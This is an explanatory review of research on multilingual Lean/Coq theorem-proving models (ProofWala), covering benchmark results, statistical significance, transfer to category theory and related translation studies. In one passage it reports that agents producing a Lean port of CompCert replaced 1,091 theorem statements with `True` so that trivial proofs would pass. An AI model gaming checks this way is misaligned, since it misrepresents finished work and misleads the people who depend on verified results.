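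By September 2026, several systems had also solved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench, a harder benchmark, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). Tsoukalas, Thakur, Chaudhuri and others created PutnamBench from the Putnam competition for university students, but they didn't test ProofWala on it because they weren't targeting competition problems.

Coq proving has moved toward agents that work more like COPRA than like ProofWala. They use large general-purpose models, look up lemmas and respond to errors. Their main difference from COPRA is that they usually edit whole proofs. The agent in *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved 90.3 percent of a sample from CoqStoq, a benchmark of Coq theorems. The general coding agents Claude Code and Codex had similar success rates but cost more.

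Zhou and colleagues argue that tactic-by-tactic search struggles with long proofs because errors accumulate and a valid tactic may not help finish the proof. Their agent gets the error message and the proof state at the point of failure, so it can revise the overall plan. Stepping through tactics remains useful for finding errors. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes tools that let an agent compile a complete proof first and work through individual tactics only if that fails. One tool tries up to 20 tactics in parallel from the same state, much like ProofWala's pool.

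Agents can now also handle whole verification projects. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes an agent that wrote about 6,000 lines of Coq proof in days with some human guidance, whereas a closely related proof had taken human experts months.

CompCert, the source of ProofWala's software verification theorems, now has a Lean version of its compiler core. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that one expert directing many agents produced it in about six weeks, with proofs of all 4,908 recorded obligations. Unlike in ProofWala's CompCert test, the agents could consult the original Coq proofs. An early review found that the agents had replaced 1,091 of the theorem statements with `True`, which Lean accepts with a trivial proof, so the team had to restore the intended statements before reconstructing the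 proofs. ProofWala doesn't face this problem when it starts from existing theorem statements.

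## Whether training on both languages helps

The 2026 paper *ProofWala* compares its multilingual model with a single-language model on five test sets. The single-language model was the Lean-only model for the Lean test set and the Coq-only model for the other four. For CategoryTheory, both models first had extra training on that library. The paper gives the scores as percentages, and the table adds the number of theorems each percentage works out to.

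| Test set | Theorems | Pass-at-1, single-language | Pass-at-1, multilingual | Pass-at-5, single-language | Pass-at-5, multilingual | Gain at 5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean (Mathlib) | 991 | 24.92% (247) | 26.84% (266) | 28.25% (280) | 30.58% (303) | +23 | 0.018 |
| MathComp | 534 | 28.28% (151) | 27.90% (149) | 30.15% (161) | 30.52% (163) | +2 | 0.355 |
| GeoCoq | 505 | 32.87% (166) | 30.89% (156) | 34.46% (174) | 35.84% (181) | +7 | 0.135 |
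| CompCert | 501 | 17.56% (88) | 17.96% (90) | 20.76% (104) | 21.96% (110) | +6 | 0.191 |
| CategoryTheory | 101 | 36.63% (37) | 44.55% (45) | 45.54% (46) | 53.47% (54) | +8 | 0.008 |

(Both papers list 536 MathComp theorems, but the percentages only give whole numbers with 534.)

The multilingual model is ahead on every test set with five attempts, but behind on MathComp and GeoCoq with one. On MathComp, GeoCoq and CompCert combined, it proves 395 theorems on the first attempt, compared with 405 for the Coq-only model, and 454 after five attempts, compared with 439.

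Most of that reversal comes from GeoCoq. With four more attempts, the Coq-only model proves 8 more theorems there and the multilingual model proves 25 more. The multilingual model does worse on the first attempt, but its attempts seem to differ more from each other, so repeating the search helps it more. On Lean, it already leads by 19 theorems on the first attempt. Whether Lean data helps with Coq therefore depends partly on how many attempts a user can run.

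Thakur and colleagues also tested both models on the competition problems in miniF2F. The multilingual model proved 64 problems (26.23 percent) and the Lean-only model proved 62 (25.41 percent). They count this as evidence of transfer to unfamiliar problems, but a lead of two problems is very small. Running the multilingual model on 8 processors instead of 20 made a larger difference, reducing its total by nine.

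### How much could be chance

The p-values come from a paired bootstrap test. For Lean, each of the 991 theorems has two results, one from each model. The test draws a random sample of 991 theorems from this list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the models. It does this many times, and the p-value is the share of samples in which the multilingual model doesn't prove more theorems. Theorems that both models prove, or both miss, don't affect the gap.

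This is the one-sided version, which tests only for an improvement. A two-sided test also checks whether adding the second language does harm, and its p-values are about twice as large. Neither paper specifies which version the group used, but the MathComp result suggests a one-sided test. If the p-values refer to five attempts, a two-sided value of 0.355 for a gap of two theorems would mean that the models disagreed on only about five of the 534 theorems, which is unlikely because both models sample their tactics at random. A one-sided value would mean roughly 15 to 30 disagreements.

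Running five tests also makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by luck. The papers don't correct for this, but the calculation is short. Two standard methods sort the p-values and give each one its own threshold, starting from the usual 0.05:

| Test set | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CategoryTheory | 0.008 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Lean | 0.018 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
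| GeoCoq | 0.135 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| CompCert | 0.191 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| MathComp | 0.355 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its threshold, which leaves only CategoryTheory significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and under it Lean is significant too. If the reported p-values are one-sided, the two-sided values are twice as large, 0.016 for CategoryTheory and 0.036 for Lean, and neither result passes either correction.

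The larger gap in the evidence is that the bootstrap covers only the choice of test theorems, not variation between training runs. The group reports one run for each model, so we don't know how much the scores would change if the group repeated the training with the same data in a different random order. A difference of 23 theorems in 991 could be large or small compared with that variation. A few more runs with different random seeds would settle this, though each takes time on a large cluster. The 2026 paper reuses the 2025 scores, so it doesn't provide a second run.

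The same problem weakens the argument from consistency. If the two kinds of model were equally good and the five comparisons were independent, the multilingual one would lead on all five test sets only about once in 32 times. But all five comparisons use the same multilingual model, and four use the same Coq-only model, so one lucky or unlucky training run could shift several results in the same direction.

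### The category theory experiment

CategoryTheory, a held-back Coq library, gives the largest gain and the lowest p-value. The group trained the Coq-only and multilingual models on this library for 1,200 more updates of eight examples each, or about 2.3 passes over its training data. The multilingual model then proved eight more of the 101 test theorems than the Coq-only model, both with one attempt and with five.

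Thakur and colleagues concluded in 2025 that multilingual training helps models generalize to "unseen domains", and they recommended such models as assistants for new formalization projects. But the unseen domain was category theory, which was new only to the Coq-only model, because the multilingual model had already seen a lot of it in Lean's Mathlib. If the gain is real, it supports the paper's main claim of transfer between languages, but it doesn't show that the model adapts better to a subject it has never seen.

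For the 2026 paper, the group looked at theorems that only the multilingual model proved, and often found similar Lean theorems in its training data. The paper gives three examples:

| Coq theorem | Lean theorem in the training data | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| ε ∘ F(η) is the identity | `adjointify_η_ε`: F(η) followed by ε is the identity | Nearly the same statement |
| Every identity arrow is monic | `cancel_mono_id`: g followed by f equals f exactly when g is the identity | Same concepts, different statements |
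| eval ∘ first(f) equals uncurry(f) | `uncurry_id_eq_ev`: uncurry(identity) equals eval | The Lean theorem is a special case |

In the first row, F is a functor, a structure-preserving map between categories, and η and ε are arrows that connect F to a second functor going in the opposite direction. In the second row, an arrow f is monic if it can be cancelled, meaning that g = h whenever f ∘ g = f ∘ h. The Coq theorem is about identity arrows, while the Lean theorem is about cancelling an arrow f already known to be monic.

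The third row is about functions that return functions. uncurry(f) takes a pair (a, b) and returns f(a)(b). On the Coq side, first(f) turns (a, b) into (f(a), b), and then eval applies the first part to the second. If f is the identity, first(f) changes nothing, so uncurry(f) equals eval, which is the Lean theorem.

These matches make transfer plausible. The model could have learned from Lean proofs which definitions to unfold or what kind of step tends to work, although it couldn't copy the proofs directly because the tactics and lemma names differ. But the examples are weak evidence on their own because the researchers started from theorems the multilingual model had proved. Mathlib is so large that many theorems the model failed to prove probably have Lean relatives too. A fairer check would sort all 101 test theorems by whether they have a close Lean counterpart and compare the gain in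 the two groups.

A more direct test would be to remove category theory from the Lean data and retrain the multilingual model. If the advantage disappeared, it must have come from what the model had learned about category theory in Lean.

The experiment also lacks a Lean-only model fine-tuned on CategoryTheory in the same way. If that model did as well as the multilingual one, Mathlib alone would explain the result. Another useful control would be a Coq-only model trained with extra Coq data as large and varied as Mathlib, because the current comparison changes the language, the amount of data and the range of subjects at once. Finding that much Coq data on suitable subjects would be difficult, but even a smaller set would help separate the effect of a second language from that of more material.

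### Broader searches

The group also compared the proof trees, which record every state a search reached and every tactic that ran without error. The average degree in the table below is the average number of those tactics leading out of a state. In each pair, the single-language model comes first.

| Test set | Average degree | Average time (seconds) | Average proof length (tactics) |
|---|---|---|---|
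| Lean | 1.54 → 1.98 | 20.7 → 30.5 | 2.07 → 2.04 |
| MathComp | 1.17 → 1.21 | 7.6 → 9.0 | 2.48 → 2.49 |
| GeoCoq | 1.18 → 1.35 | 74.4 → 107.2 | 10.70 → 9.25 |
| CompCert | 1.40 → 1.58 | 70.3 → 59.9 | 5.03 → 4.79 |
| CategoryTheory | 2.30 → 2.19 | 27.4 → 39.2 | 3.04 → 3.49 |

The multilingual model usually finds more working tactics per state and searches longer than the single-language models, which more often run out of working tactics early and stop. It also tends to find more separate proofs of the same theorem. Thakur and colleagues argue that this wider exploration makes success more likely. Captions in the 2025 paper describe the higher number of working tactics and the longer searches as holding on all test sets, but on average the multilingual model finds fewer working tactics per state on CategoryTheory and searches for less time on CompCert.

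The exception on CategoryTheory matters because the multilingual model gains most there. Having more tactics to choose from can't fully explain that gain, so the model's tactics were probably better suited to the goals. This fits the idea that it had learned something about category theory from Lean.

The longer times are harder to interpret because they appear to cover only successful searches. A model that proves a few more hard theorems will have a higher average even if it is no slower on the rest. On Lean, 23 extra proofs at about 150 seconds each would explain the whole increase.

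The models' proofs are all about the same length, and they are shorter than the human proofs. In Lean they average about two tactics, while the human proofs in the test set average 4.4. In GeoCoq they average 9 to 11 tactics, compared with 25 for the human proofs. Some of the difference may be because the models find shortcuts, but most of the theorems they prove are probably among the easier ones. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a second language helps with long proofs.

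Overfitting could also explain the difference without any transfer. If the heavier repetition in training made the single-language models overconfident, they would keep sampling the same few tactics and additional attempts would help them less, which is the pattern on GeoCoq.

### Other work on joint training

The closest earlier study, *Multi-language Diversity Benefits Autoformalization* (Jiang, Li and Jamnik, 2024), is about translating informal mathematics into a formal language. Jiang, Li and Jamnik trained models on MMA, a dataset of 332,000 pairs, each with a formal statement from Isabelle or Lean and an English version by GPT-4. As in ProofWala, the joint and single-language models received the same number of updates. The models had to write formal statements but not prove them, and their prompts named the target language.

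Two experts graded 100 outputs per model and language without knowing which model had produced them. The table gives the share that needed at most a trivial correction:

| Base model | Isabelle: single-language → joint | Lean: single-language → joint |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 33 billion parameters | 6% → 18% | 10% → 16% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 20% → 29% | 26% → 31% |

Joint training helped in all four comparisons, even though the joint models were trained on only about a quarter as much Lean material as the Lean-only ones. The experts also rated the effort needed to correct each output on a scale from 0 to 4. For Isabelle, the average fell from 2.79 to 2.42, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. For Lean, it fell from 2.67 to 2.50, but the intervals overlap, so the evidence for Lean is weaker.

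Joint training lowered one measure, the share of Isabelle statements that the proof assistant accepted, from 36 to 24 percent on miniF2F and from 30 to 18 percent on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Jiang, Li and Jamnik explain that Isabelle accepts statements with missing type information, and the Isabelle-only model wrote many of these. They consider the expert ratings more reliable than the acceptance rate.

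Their training curves also suggest that overfitting could be a problem in ProofWala. After about 20,000 updates, the single-language models' loss on held-out data began to rise, while the joint model's levelled off. Loss penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Yet the Lean-only model still finished slightly ahead of the joint model in how often its top guess for the next token was right, so a model can evidently become overconfident while its best guess remains good. The Lean-only model in that study made 13.2 passes over its data, fewer than ProofWala's single-language models, so the same could easily have happened to them.

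Chan, Souliman and colleagues (2025) offer weak counter-evidence in *Lean-ing on Quality*. They used GPT-4 with six worked examples to write English versions of Lean theorems, then trained GPT-2, a small older model, on the resulting 348 pairs. Its loss on ProofNet was 3.12, compared with 3.88 after training on the multilingual MMA dataset, which has about 150 times as many tokens. This suggests that more languages can't make up for poor data, but it isn't a clean test of joint training because the two datasets also differ in quality and size. Chan and colleagues also measured only loss and didn't check the statements the model wrote.

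Thakur and colleagues also contrast ProofWala with XLM-R, a model trained on text in about 100 natural languages. They cite XLM-R as an example of negative transfer, in which training on other languages weakens what a model learns about a language with little text of its own. They suggest that formal languages avoid this because they share more structure. But ProofWala is trained on only two languages, which compete much less for a model's capacity than a hundred do. It may also show some negative transfer, since the multilingual model proves ten fewer GeoCoq theorems than the Coq-only model on the first attempt.

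MMA shows that joint training can help models much larger than ProofWala's, at least in writing statements. As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a comparable experiment on proof search with a larger prover.

### Evidence from translation

Several newer studies test whether a model can translate existing statements or proofs from one proof assistant to another. They give some idea of what the languages share, but they don't test whether training on both helps a model find new proofs.

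*Babel-formal* (Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau, 2025) tested translation between Lean and Coq on a small benchmark of 14 files with 117 lemmas. One method used GPT-5 to translate the proof script directly. The other went through the proof term, the fully explicit proof that the tactics build. Lean and Coq have closely related logical foundations, so their proof terms can be similar even when the scripts look different. Both methods worked on some proofs, and combining them worked best. This supports the idea that proofs in the two languages share a common structure, but ProofWala's models train on goals and tactics, not on proof terms.

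A larger benchmark, *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, July 2026), suggests that the similar foundations of Lean and Coq don't help much with translation in practice. It tested five general-purpose models on translating proofs among Lean, Coq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Each model got one try per proof, with no examples or error messages. The best, GPT-5.5, translated 10.5 percent of the proofs. Its success rate was 29.7 percent on self-contained files but 5.2 percent on files from real libraries, where a proof depends on existing lemmas, naming conventions and built-in automation. Averaged over the five models, the success rate was 3.0 percent from Lean to Coq and 1.4 percent from Coq to Lean, no better than between proof assistants with different foundations.

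Library mismatch also affects ProofWala, because the model can't learn the lemma names in a Coq library from Lean data. This may be one reason why the gains on MathComp, GeoCoq and CompCert are small, and why a larger gain followed the extra training on CategoryTheory, which exposed both models to that library's names.

Translation can do better than these low scores. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues (2025) used several rounds of error feedback to translate 478 of 488 miniF2F problem statements into Coq. Experts checked 150 of them and found three errors. In *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, Gross (January 2026) announced Lean versions of 1,276 theorem statements from a Coq textbook, with proofs that they match the originals.

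One ITPEval experiment comes closer to ProofWala's question by testing whether working in several formal languages at once helps with one of them. Wu and colleagues asked the models to turn 100 informal miniF2F problems into Lean statements. When the models wrote only Lean, 4.8 percent of the statements passed Lean's checks, compared with 10.6 percent when they wrote versions for all four proof assistants in the same answer. No training took place, and a statement that passes the check may still have the wrong meaning. The effect varied widely between models, with GPT-5.5 going from 2 accepted statements to 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 going from 13 to 12. Wu and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test in larger, better controlled experiments.
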